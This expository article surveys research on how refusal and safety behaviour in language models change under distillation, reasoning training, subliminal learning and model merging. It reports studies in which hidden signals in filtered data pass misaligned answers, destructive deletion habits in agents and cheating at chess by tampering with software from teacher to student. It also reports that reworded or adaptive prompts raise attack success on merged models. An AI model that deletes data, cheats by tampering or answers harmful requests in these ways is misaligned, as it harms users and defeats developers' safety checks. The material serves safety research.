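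The results for reinforcement learning are the hardest to interpret, because none of the three models was trained from the original it is paired with. DeepScaleR was trained from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter student, and the two have almost the same toxicity (23.59 and 23.29) and refuse ethics questions at similar rates (46.4% and 49.8%). Reinforcement learning apparently changed little here, and most of the difference from the Qwen chat model was already present in the distilled student. The two Qwen3 models are siblings of the chat model they are paired with, and one was released before it. Users can compare these pairs to see how two available models differ, but the comparisons don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

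### The fall in safety from 80 to 20 percent

The audit's most striking result is a fall in safety from roughly 80% to 20% on HADES, a set of harmful requests involving violence, fraud, self-harm and similar subjects. The safety score is 100% minus the attack success rate.

This result covers only the DeepSeek distilled models and their originals. Kini and colleagues give no scores for individual models on this test, so one or two very weak distilled models could account for much of the fall. The summary chart that contains the figure also combines results from different training routes, so it does not show the profile of any single model. For each category, it uses the route with the worst average, which is fine-tuning on traces for toxicity, ethics and privacy, and reinforcement learning for stereotyping.

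A fall of 60 points would still be serious. It is also much larger than the changes another team found in the same four students and two larger ones.

### The DeepSeek-R1 distilled models of 2025

In January 2025, DeepSeek released six distilled models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Zhang, Lei and colleagues at the telecom company China Unicom compared each one with a Qwen or Llama chat model on CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese-language benchmark. One part of the benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions about which content is risky. The other measures how often a model declines to answer risky questions and how often its replies are harmful. The table gives percentages before and after distillation.

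| Original | Risk recognition | Refusal | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 51.5 → 54.4 | 59.0 → 59.0 | 15.8 → 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 70.0 → 66.5 | 64.2 → 60.5 | 7.1 → 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.2 → 76.5 | 60.7 → 59.4 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.6 → 81.9 | 63.9 → 59.4 | 0.0 → 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 87.7 → 82.1 | 63.7 → 62.9 | 0.0 → 0.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87.4 → 82.6 | 52.5 → 55.1 | 6.9 → 3.5 |

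Harmful replies became rarer in four of the six pairs but appeared in the other two, whose original models had given none. Recognition of risky content fell most in the models that had been best at it. Discrimination was the weakest subject, and all six distilled models refused fewer questions about it than their originals did. Some gains may come from better Chinese rather than better judgment, particularly for Llama-3.1-8B, which Zhang, Lei and colleagues suggest had seen little Chinese text in pretraining.

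A more basic problem with treating these as before-and-after results is that the students may not have started from the chat models they are compared with. The China Unicom paper and Kini and colleagues name different originals for the two smallest students, and DeepSeek's model cards name neither set. The cards list pretrained models as the starting points for five of the six students, and those five had no chat safety training to lose. Comparing them with chat models shows what a user gives up by choosing the distilled version, but it can't show how much safety survived distillation.

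Only the 70-billion-parameter Llama student started from a chat model. After distillation, its refusal rate rose slightly and its harmful replies fell by half, although it got worse at recognizing risky content. So the one direct comparison gives little sign that distillation destroyed refusals, at least in Chinese.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues then fine-tuned all six students on about 50,000 examples that mixed safety instructions with reasoning traces. On average, refusal rose from 59.4% to 66.9%, above the chat models' 60.7%. Harmful replies fell from 3.1% to 1.6%, and recognition of risky content rose from 74.0% to 83.1%. Reasoning scores fell by at most 3.1 points on a mathematics test and 4.1 points on a coding test. The same team wrote the benchmark and the training data, so the improvement may be smaller on other tests.

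Adding safety examples can weaken reasoning more than this. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that ordinary safety fine-tuning weakened reasoning in s1.1-7B, one of the models in the audit. Rewriting the examples to resemble the model's own output preserved more of its reasoning ability. With one dataset, the rewritten examples also reduced harmful output on a separate test to 4.8%, compared with 17.1% for the ordinary examples.

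### How reasoning models of 2026 compare

By 2026, some reasoning models were among the safest open models and others were among the least safe. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models and ranked them by their worst results under several kinds of hostile prompting. The three safest were all reasoning models: GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B. DeepSeek's distilled models did consistently worse than their comparison models and were one of the three most vulnerable families.

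Small reasoning models still tend to do badly on safety. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, found that two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters gave unsafe answers to more than half of harmful requests, compared with at most 5.5% for three commercial models.

VibeThinker-3B, a newer model built on Qwen2.5-3B, stayed much closer to the original model's level of safety. In a test with eight replies per request, 15.4% of its replies were unsafe, compared with 10.5% for Qwen2.5-3B. The judge read the reasoning trace as well as the answer. On a larger set of requests, VibeThinker often produced no final answer (36% of the time on one benchmark), and the team didn't count those cases as safe.

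Latif and colleagues also reduced VibeThinker's unsafe rate with only 30 training prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless. At each step, their method made 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scored their replies, and moved the weights toward the alterations that scored well, while a further term pulled the weights back toward their starting values. The unsafe rate fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, and accuracy on a mathematics test went from 93.0% to 92.5%. This was a single training run, and the same AI judge scored the training and the test, so the result needs repeating. Even so, it suggests that restoring the original model's level of safety need not take much data.

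### Does the loss come from the teacher, missing examples or the format?

A distilled reasoning model could be unsafe because its teacher was, because its training contained too few safety examples, or because writing a long reasoning trace makes it more likely to comply with harmful requests. Released models that are compared with each other usually differ in all three respects.

The reasoning format is the easiest to isolate, because users can switch Qwen3's thinking mode on and off without changing the weights. Latif and colleagues did this and measured the share of final answers that were unsafe.

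| Qwen3 size (billion parameters) | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The rate rose at every size, although the change in the largest model was not quite statistically significant. When the judge also counted harmful text in the trace, the increases were between 5 and 13 points. The format therefore matters, but its effect is too small to explain a fall from 80% to 20%. Reasoning itself may not be what caused the increases, since Qwen's developers could have given the thinking mode less safety training.

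Harmless reasoning traces can also weaken a model's existing refusals. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 chat models on 10,000 traces about mathematics, code and general reasoning. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7-billion-parameter model. The harmful replies were concentrated among those with extended thinking, which again suggests that the reasoning format is a cause.

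The team then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' activations. After fine-tuning, a probe still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy. But another probe, which had predicted the original model's refusals, now did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. This fits the earlier finding that models detect harm separately from deciding whether to refuse.

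To prevent the loss of refusals, Zhu and colleagues repeated the training with an added penalty:

L = L_CE + γ × (average of d² over selected layers), where d = (h_new − h_old) · s

L_CE is the ordinary training loss on the traces. The vector s points from activations on compliant replies toward activations on refusals, much like the refusal direction. The difference h_new − h_old is the change in the model's activations from training, so d measures movement along s. With γ set to 0.5, compliance ended at 10.0% and 11.3%, no higher than before training.

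Both runs used the same teacher traces and neither included safety examples, yet limiting one kind of internal drift was enough to prevent the loss of safety behavior. Neither the traces nor the lack of safety examples therefore made that loss unavoidable. In the 7-billion-parameter model, however, the penalty worked largely by making extended thinking less common, so the result doesn't clearly separate the effect of drift from the effect of format.

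The effect also isn't universal. The researchers looked for cases in which safety fell while reasoning held up or improved, and found none in Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B. This criterion would miss safety losses in models whose reasoning also got worse. Ministral did become much worse at reasoning, but it became no more willing to answer harmful requests.

Adding safety examples helps, but this doesn't establish that a lack of them made a model unsafe, because they would probably help most unsafe models, whatever the cause. Better evidence comes from OLMo 3, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints from each stage of training. Latif and colleagues found that the pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of requests on SORRY-Bench. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone left the rate at 35.1%, while full post-training reduced it to 7.6% for the reasoning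 version and 3.9% for the ordinary chat version. Most of the safety therefore came from something other than reasoning practice. The two full versions had different training data, so the remaining gap between them could come from either the data or the format.

DeepSeek-R1, the teacher, has a poor reputation for safety. Zhang, Lei and colleagues cite a test in which it complied with all 50 harmful prompts. In their own test, however, it refused more often than every student and every original model, which doesn't fit a simple account of students copying a weak teacher. Its scores, calculated by comparing their averages with and without DeepSeek-R1, were about 68% for refusal and 0.7% for harmful replies.

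Choosing a safer teacher doesn't reliably produce a safer student. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, had several reasoning models write traces that applied safety rules to harmful and harmless requests, filtered out unsafe replies, and trained six chat models on the rest. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful replies, but their students weren't consistently safer.

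When a student gave an unsafe reply, its activations tended to resemble those of the same model before training. So for each request, the researchers chose the one of eight replies whose activations least resembled the earlier model's. This reduced attack success rates by 28 to 35% on three tests, but also somewhat reduced general ability. The result suggests that many failures are old behavior that the new training didn't replace, though the resemblance alone doesn't prove it.

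None of these studies trains the same student on both a safe teacher's and an unsafe teacher's traces for the same mathematics problems. A teacher's influence through ordinary reasoning traces therefore remains the least tested of the three explanations.

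## Traits that pass from teacher to student through unrelated data

A teacher model can pass a trait to a student through data that has no visible connection to that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning, and published their main results in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In their best-known experiment, a model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too.

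This matters for safety because developers often generate training data with one model, remove anything objectionable, and train another model on the rest.

### The experiment, step by step

The researchers started with a single model, GPT-4.1 in the main version. They made one copy the teacher by telling it in a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that it loved owls. They then asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers and discarded any reply that broke the required format or referred to the trait.

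Next they fine-tuned the student, a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 without the owl prompt, on the remaining lists. Fine-tuning on any number lists might change a model's answers, so they trained a control student in the same way on lists from a teacher with no favorite animal. They then asked both students neutral questions, such as what their favorite animal was.

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named the teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

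The team repeated the experiment with a misaligned teacher, one that gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. Scientific American reports that this time they also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. ECOticias' *AI models can secretly pass hidden traits to other models through data* (2026) reports that the student gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model and under 1% for the controls. False answers on TruthfulQA rose by 2%, so any effect on honesty was small.

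The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained students on number lists from malicious teachers. Qwen2.5-7B, which had given no misaligned answers before this training, gave them 29.5% of the time afterward, while Llama-3.1-8B gave them only 0.6% of the time.

### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that suggests why this happens. It applies when the teacher and student start from identical weights and the teacher takes one small gradient step toward some goal, such as liking owls. If the student then takes a sufficiently small gradient step toward matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, that step cannot move the student away from the teacher. To first order, the student either gets closer to the teacher's goal or stays where it was.

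A linear model with two weights shows the reason. Its output for an input (x₁, x₂) is

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Let the input t = (1, 2) stand for a question about owls and u = (1, −1) for a request to continue a list of numbers. The teacher and student both start with weights (0, 0). Training on t moves the teacher's weights along t, say to (0.1, 0.2). Its output on the owl question rises to 0.5, and its output on the number request falls to −0.1 as a side effect.

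The student trains only on u, where it is off by −0.1. For squared error, its weight update is the step size times the error times the input. With a step size of 0.5, the update is 0.5 × (−0.1) × (1, −1) = (−0.05, 0.05). The student's output on the owl question is now −0.05 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.05. This is closer to the teacher's output, even though the student did not train on that question and its first weight moved in the wrong direction.

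In general, if Δ is the teacher's change in weights and η is the step size, the student's step is η(Δ·u)u. Its overlap with the teacher's change is η(Δ·u)², which can't be negative because it is a square times a positive step size. The overlap is zero only if the change had no effect on the teacher's answer to u.

Now suppose the student starts at (−0.2, 0.1), where its output on the owl question is also 0. Its output on u is −0.3, so matching the teacher's −0.1 requires a step of (0.1, −0.1), which lowers its owl output to −0.1. Most of the gap between the two models came from their different starting points, and this outweighed the small part due to owls.

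Networks with many layers are more complicated, but *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a matrix version of the same square for a network whose outputs share their earlier layers.

The theorem gives a direction but no size, and it covers a single step, while real training takes hundreds or thousands. It also describes a teacher whose weights have changed. The owl teacher had the same weights as its student and differed only in its prompt, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the most famous result. (Cloud and colleagues found that teachers fine-tuned to have a preference can pass it on too.)

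Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied trait transfer over many training steps in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. They used a small network with ten outputs for recognizing handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student started from the same weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise, but it classified real digits with 55% accuracy, where chance is 10%.

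The student's training gradient pointed slightly toward better digit recognition on 78% of steps, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs just as well as before. This small bias, repeated over many steps, was enough to transfer the skill.

### Teachers and students from different base models

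*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Liu and colleagues tested every pairing of three models. To make transfer more likely, they trained each student on the 10,000 number lists that the student's own probabilities ranked as most typical of the trait. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from students of a malicious teacher.

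| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 45.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Llama | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemma | 0.0 | 0.8 | 8.2 |

Only Qwen and Gemma students whose teacher was the same kind of model showed a clear effect. The results for owls were similar, with rates of 7 to 29% when teacher and student matched and at most 2.1% when they didn't.

Traits can also pass without a shared start. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small pretrained models that differ in known ways, including their initial weights and the order of their training data. When teacher and student were the same model from the Pythia family, 97% of students trained on the teacher's numbers ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When both initial weights and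 data order differed, 19% of students beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows that a shared start is sufficient under its assumptions, not that it is necessary.

Using different models as teacher and student seems to give less protection in on-policy distillation, where the teacher only scores the student's own text. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including between two generations of Qwen. Much of this signal was not very hidden, because the teacher's probabilities favored animal words even though the training text didn't mention bears. Leaving those words out of the training loss sharply reduced transfer.

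### The September 2026 reproduction

GPT-4.1 is no longer available for fine-tuning, so nobody can repeat the original experiment exactly. In September, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) ran a version of it on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Ministral-8B in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They gave their teachers favorite actors and politicians as well as favorite animals. They collected 30,000 lists from each teacher and trained students on 10,000 that passed the filter.

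They confirmed the basic result, and some effects in Qwen were large. The control student named Donald Trump as its favorite politician about 0.06% of the time, while a student trained on numbers generated by a teacher that favored Trump named him about 78% of the time. The effect was smaller overall in Gemma.

Ministral showed almost no transfer for any kind of trait, and the team doesn't know why. Transfer also failed in Qwen when the teachers favored elephants, dogs or tigers; their students named those animals less often than the control did. Transfer was weaker when the teachers wrote chess moves instead of numbers. The filter checked only the notation, so many of the moves were probably illegal, and this noise may account for some of the difference.

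As a side effect of the training, Qwen's share of usable answers to questions about its favorite animal fell from about 99% to about 50%. Before training, it declined to name a favorite politician 20 to 25% of the time, and it declined less often after training on numbers from a teacher that loved a particular politician. This could be considered a loss of refusal, although the model may have declined less often only because it now had a favorite to name.

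### Drift along a trait direction

Liu and colleagues explain transfer as the gradual movement of the student along a trait direction. They start from a quantity called the preference gap, which they compute for each reply r:

G(r) = log P(r | trait prompt) − average of log P(r | neutral prompt)

The gap is positive if the trait prompt makes a model more likely to write that reply. The average gap over replies that the teacher writes under the trait prompt can't be negative, because it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's outputs with and without the trait prompt, averaged over the neutral prompts. So if the prompt to love owls changes the teacher's choice of numbers at all, the lists contain a statistical trace of it.

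A student with the same weights has the same gaps, so training that makes the lists more probable tends to push the student toward the state the owl prompt would have put it in. One list has little influence, and the correlation between a list's gap and the movement it caused was between 0.05 and 0.27. But when the team sorted lists into groups by gap and trained a student on each group, the correlation after 200 steps was 0.77 to 0.85.

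To test whether the drift causes the trait, Liu and colleagues penalized the student for moving too far along the direction. In Qwen, the penalty cut misaligned answers from 29.5% to 6.4% and the preference for owls from 30.7% to 1.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. This is fairly strong evidence that drift causes the trait, but drift alone isn't sufficient. Llama also drifted measurably after training on a malicious teacher's lists, yet it almost never gave misaligned answers. Developers can use the penalty only if they know which trait to guard against.

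Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a prompt giving the teacher a trait acts much like adding a fixed direction to its activations, and that the student learns a similar direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it generated its numbers, its students acquired almost none of the trait.

The direction also helps predict which traits will pass. For four animals, adding the direction to Qwen's activations didn't make Qwen prefer the animal, and none of those preferences transferred. Blank and colleagues attribute the weak transfer between different models to the direction affecting numbers differently in each model.

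Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. Blank and colleagues saw it only with LoRA, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) draws a similar conclusion, but Tang and colleagues later produced it in a small Pythia model while training all the weights. A single direction can't account for everything that transfers. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters and then trained a student on its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the best single direction they could find raised it only to 48.8%.

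### Unsafe behavior passing between agents

Animal preferences are easy to measure but harmless. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied a more worrying trait, a tendency to delete things. Their models were agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools.

Researchers fine-tuned a Llama-3.1-8B teacher on 150 tasks in which deleting something was correct. The teacher then wrote plans for safe tasks, such as producing reports, and the researchers removed every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove" or "wipe". They trained a student from the same base model on the remaining plans. On 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

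Part of that increase came from the style of the plans rather than the teacher's habit. The plans were short and went straight to a single action, and students trained on short plans from a harmless teacher also became hastier. A control teacher, trained on the same tasks with reversible actions in place of deletion, produced a student that was destructive 6.9% of the time. The team then let the agents investigate before acting and executed their tool calls. In this test, the biased teacher's student destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the control student and 6.4% for the original model.

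The results varied widely between training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8% in the first test. The data was also more closely related to the trait than lists of numbers are, because the safe tasks came from the same kind of office work and the prompts still listed the destructive tools. With a Qwen student, the average rate rose only from 16.2% to 25.5%, and one of the three runs ended below the starting rate. But students nearly always obeyed when a task explicitly forbade deletion.

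Dubiński and colleagues found a similar effect with data that contained only lists of numbers. They pushed a Qwen teacher to cheat in a chess game that it could win only by tampering with the software. Students trained on the teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of unmodified or randomly altered teachers tried to cheat in at most 7.3%.

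### Filters and shared bases

These experiments suggest that filtering a dataset does not guarantee a safe student. Dang and colleagues added a second filter, a language model that checked every remaining plan for signs of destructive intent. It removed one plan out of 1,200, and the students were no safer. Training on text that contradicts a trait may not stop the trait from passing on either. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher with a preference for dolphins paraphrased texts, and training on the paraphrases increased students' preference for dolphins by 19.1 points when the texts were unrelated to the preference and by 18.1 points when they contradicted it.

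A filter might supply part of the signal. Dang's first filter removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans, and which plans remained could itself reflect the teacher's habit. This can't be the whole explanation, because transfer continued in larger models that lost few plans. But Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, show that selection alone can change a model's behavior. They shifted models' favorite animals by choosing which random numbers to leave out of the training loss, with no teacher involved.

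In some kinds of training, the student sees no text written by the teacher, so a developer has none to filter. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models on lists of syllables or numbers that the models wrote themselves. A judge model with a favorite animal scored the lists. The students' animal preferences moved toward the judge's in 17 of 48 setups. The shifts were tiny, typically too small to change which animal a student named, but developers commonly use model judges in post-training.

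The second consequence is for developers who build many models from one base. Using one of these models to write training data for another is convenient, but hidden transfer is strongest between models that share a base. If one checkpoint picks up an unwanted trait, its outputs can pass the trait to later versions even after developers carefully clean the data. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Live Science that he thinks such accidents are more likely than deliberate misuse at the largest AI companies. Choosing a teacher from another model family reduces the risk when the training data consists of number lists, but Tang's results suggest that it offers less protection in on-policy distillation.

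Developers therefore need to test the teacher's behavior as well as the student's. The tests should cover more than the trait they are worried about, because Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's.

### Do good traits pass the same way?

The theorem applies equally to good and bad traits, so a cautious teacher should in principle be able to pass on its caution through lists of numbers. No published experiment appears to have shown this for refusal or honesty. The letter-counting result shows that a useful skill can pass this way, but it doesn't show that values can.

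The nearest evidence comes from Dang and colleagues, whose control teacher preferred reversible actions. On tasks that required deletion, its student chose a reversible action 82.7% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the original model. But the filter removed only destructive actions, so the student probably saw many reversible ones and may have copied them. Avoiding a required deletion is also closer to over-refusal than to good judgment.

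Refusal is still a promising candidate for this kind of transfer. Blank and colleagues found that traits pass when a single direction can produce them, and the refusal direction can produce refusal. Students lost refusals in the ordinary distillation experiments described earlier, but those experiments don't settle the question because the teachers and students were different sizes and so did not start from the same weights. Researchers could test this directly by giving safety training to one copy of a model with weak refusals, having that copy write lists of numbers, and training another copy of the weak model on them. They would train a control student on lists written by the weak model itself, then compare how often the two students refused harmful and harmless requests.

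## Merging a safe model with specialist models

Merging, unlike distillation and fine-tuning, requires no training. In a few minutes, a developer can combine the weights of a safe chat model with those of an existing model that is good at code or medicine. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that public sites now host tens of thousands of merged models. Because merging involves no training on new text, any change in a merged model's refusals comes from the source models and the way the developer combines them.

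### Task vectors and merging methods

Most merging methods build on an idea from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They subtracted a base model's weights from the weights of the same model after fine-tuning and called the difference a task vector. A developer can add several task vectors to one base:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

Here θ is all of a model's weights, τ₁ and τ₂ are task vectors, and each λ scales one of them. With a single task vector, λ = 0 gives the base model and λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model. The models must have the same architecture so that their weights correspond, and applying a task vector to a different base model causes additional problems.

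A task vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including changes the developer didn't want. If training on medical text also weakened a model's refusals, adding the medical task vector to a safe model adds that weakness too. Subtracting a task vector can reduce an unwanted behavior. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little loss of fluency.

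The simplest merging method is linear averaging, which takes the mean of the models' weights. For two models fine-tuned from the same base, this is the same as adding half of each task vector to the base. But the two vectors may push a weight in opposite directions and partly cancel. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, found such conflicts even between two models, and more of them as the number of models grew. Their method, TIES, resolves each conflict by keeping only the changes in one direction.

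Suppose that refusal training changed two weights by 0.2 and 0.3, while code training changed the same weights by −0.6 and 0.1.

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal task vector | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Code task vector | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| Linear average | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| TIES | −0.6 | 0.2 |

TIES first trims each task vector by setting its smallest changes to zero. The standard recipe keeps only the largest 20%, but assume here that it keeps all four values. TIES then chooses a sign for each weight by adding up the changes. For the first weight, 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so it chooses the negative sign. Finally, it averages only the changes that have the chosen sign. This gives −0.6 for the first weight and 0.2, the mean of 0.3 and 0.1, for the second. The developer multiplies the result by λ and adds it to the base.

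TIES has discarded the refusal update to the first weight and moved that weight by the same amount as code training did. Linear averaging also moved it in the direction of the larger update, but only by 0.2. TIES protects large updates from dilution at the expense of smaller ones, which is bad for refusals if safety training made small changes. Trimming can sometimes help. If trimming had kept only the larger change in each vector, the result would have been −0.6 and 0.3, and the main refusal update would have survived in full.

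The experiments below also use DARE, DARE-TIES and SLERP. DARE sets a random share of each task vector to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. DARE-TIES combines this with the election of signs. SLERP interpolates between two models' weights along an arc instead of a straight line.

### Llama-3 and a biology model

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) showed in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* how much safety can depend on λ. They merged Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safe chat model, with OpenBioLLM-8B, a biology specialist that often answered harmful requests. Their alignment score is the percentage of replies to 1,733 unsafe prompts that another language model judged safe.

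An automatic search tried many values of λ and the other TIES settings, and kept the values that made the merged model best at predicting a set of example answers. In one run the examples covered only the specialist's subject, and in another they also included harmful questions paired with refusals written by the source models.

| Model | Alignment | Biology accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 97.9 | 68.9 |
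| OpenBioLLM | 48.3 | 71.8 |
| TIES, tuned on domain data | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| TIES, tuned on domain and safety data | 96.0 | 73.6 |
| TIES, settings chosen by hand | 89.3 | 74.1 |

The three merges were almost equally good at biology but differed by up to 16 points in safety, so a developer who checked only biology could have chosen any of them. The safety data only helped the search find a mixture that kept more of Llama-3's refusals; it didn't teach the model to refuse. This merge involves a single task vector, OpenBioLLM minus Llama-3, so TIES had no sign conflicts to resolve and the search mostly adjusted how much of OpenBioLLM to add.

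Some of the 16-point gap probably reflects poor domain data, which the specialist had generated. With real biology questions, the search without safety data reached an alignment score of 89.7, and adding real safety data raised it to 96.2. Both merges scored 73.8 on biology. The 6.5-point difference in alignment is a better estimate of what safety data adds when the domain data is good.

A second pair of models gave worse results. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 91.5 for alignment, and MAmmoTH-2-7B, a science and mathematics specialist, scored 64.8. Their merge scored 61.6 when tuned on domain data, below both source models. With safety data it scored 78.1, 13 points below Mistral. A merge of three other models scored 49.1, although the least safe of the three scored 65.0. So a developer can't assume that a merged model will be at least as safe as its least safe source.

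Hammoud and colleagues didn't report over-refusal. The biology tests were mostly multiple-choice, so a merged model could have started refusing to answer ordinary medical questions without lowering its test scores.

### A harmless math skill on three bases

OpenBioLLM was already unsafe before the merge. Ma and colleagues tested what happens when the added skill is harmless. They made 120 merged models from three bases, two kinds of added model, four merging methods and five values of λ. Half of the merges added a version of the base fine-tuned on math problems. For comparison, the other half added a model with its refusals deliberately removed.

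The team gave each merge 400 harmful requests from HarmBench and counted a reply as harmful only if two judges agreed. The table shows attack success rates in percent for the math merges made by simply adding the task vector.

| Base | Unmerged | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5 | 17.5 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
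| Mistral-7B | 48.3 | 51.5 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 65.2 |

The four methods differed little, giving rates within 3.5 points of each other. The effect depended heavily on the base model. Adding the math skill made Mistral clearly less safe, while Qwen and Llama appeared to become safer.

That apparent improvement is largely a judging error. It came mostly from requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where the judges had marked many of the unmerged models' replies as violations. The researchers ran HarmBench's own check, which looks for verbatim copying, on a sample and found no violations before or after merging. Merging in the math skill therefore did no visible harm to the safety of Qwen and Llama on this test, but it probably didn't improve it much either.

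Ma and colleagues attribute Mistral's loss to its weak safety training, which left it with refusals that any change could erode. That is plausible, but Mistral was the only weakly aligned base in the study, and it differs from the other two bases in many other ways.

Other merging results also suggest that the base model affects safety more than the merging method does. In *Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging* (2026), seven standard methods gave average safety scores between 0.40 and 0.45 (out of 1) on Llama-3.2-3B. Three of the same methods gave 0.74 to 0.80 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The second base is larger as well as safety-trained, so safety training may not explain the whole difference.

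*MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that merging works better on stronger base models, but its main score can hide a loss of safety. The score is an average over five skills, including safety, of the share of each specialist's performance that the merged model keeps. A merged model that kept only half of the safety specialist's performance but all of the other four's would still score 0.90.

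Ma and colleagues also tried to predict the damage from the weights alone. They estimated which directions in weight space are linked to refusal and measured how much of each task vector lay along them. The math vectors had an overlap of about 0.1% on all three bases, yet Mistral's attack success rate rose by 17 points. On Qwen, the task vector for general instruction following had an overlap of 3.4% but raised the rate from 20% to 28%. A small overlap is therefore weak evidence that a merge is safe.

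### Fixed prompts and adaptive tests

The results so far come from fixed-prompt tests, which send each harmful request once in a set wording. An adaptive test changes the request to suit the model, as a determined user might. Ma and colleagues ran an automated adaptive search on 50 of the requests. They also tested several rewordings of each request. This second test isn't fully adaptive, because every model got the same rewordings, but it was often more effective than the search.

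The Qwen and Llama math merges looked about equally safe on fixed prompts. At λ = 0.6, Qwen's complied with 10% of the 50 requests and Llama's with 6%. In the adaptive search, the rates rose to 28% for Qwen and 12% for Llama. With reworded requests, Qwen's math merges complied 66 to 76% of the time and Llama's 22 to 24%. For Qwen at λ = 0.6, the search turned eight safe replies into harmful ones and no harmful replies into safe ones, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

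This could mean that merging leaves ordinary refusals in place but weakens their resistance to attacks. Ma and colleagues set out to test that idea, which follows naturally from shallow alignment. The test requires comparing each merge with its own base, as in the table below (attack success rates in percent, λ = 0.6).

| Base | Fixed prompts, base | Fixed prompts, merge | Reworded, base | Reworded, merge |
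|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 10 | 76 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8 | 14 | 54 | 70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 2 | 64 | 60 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 14 | 16 | 14 |

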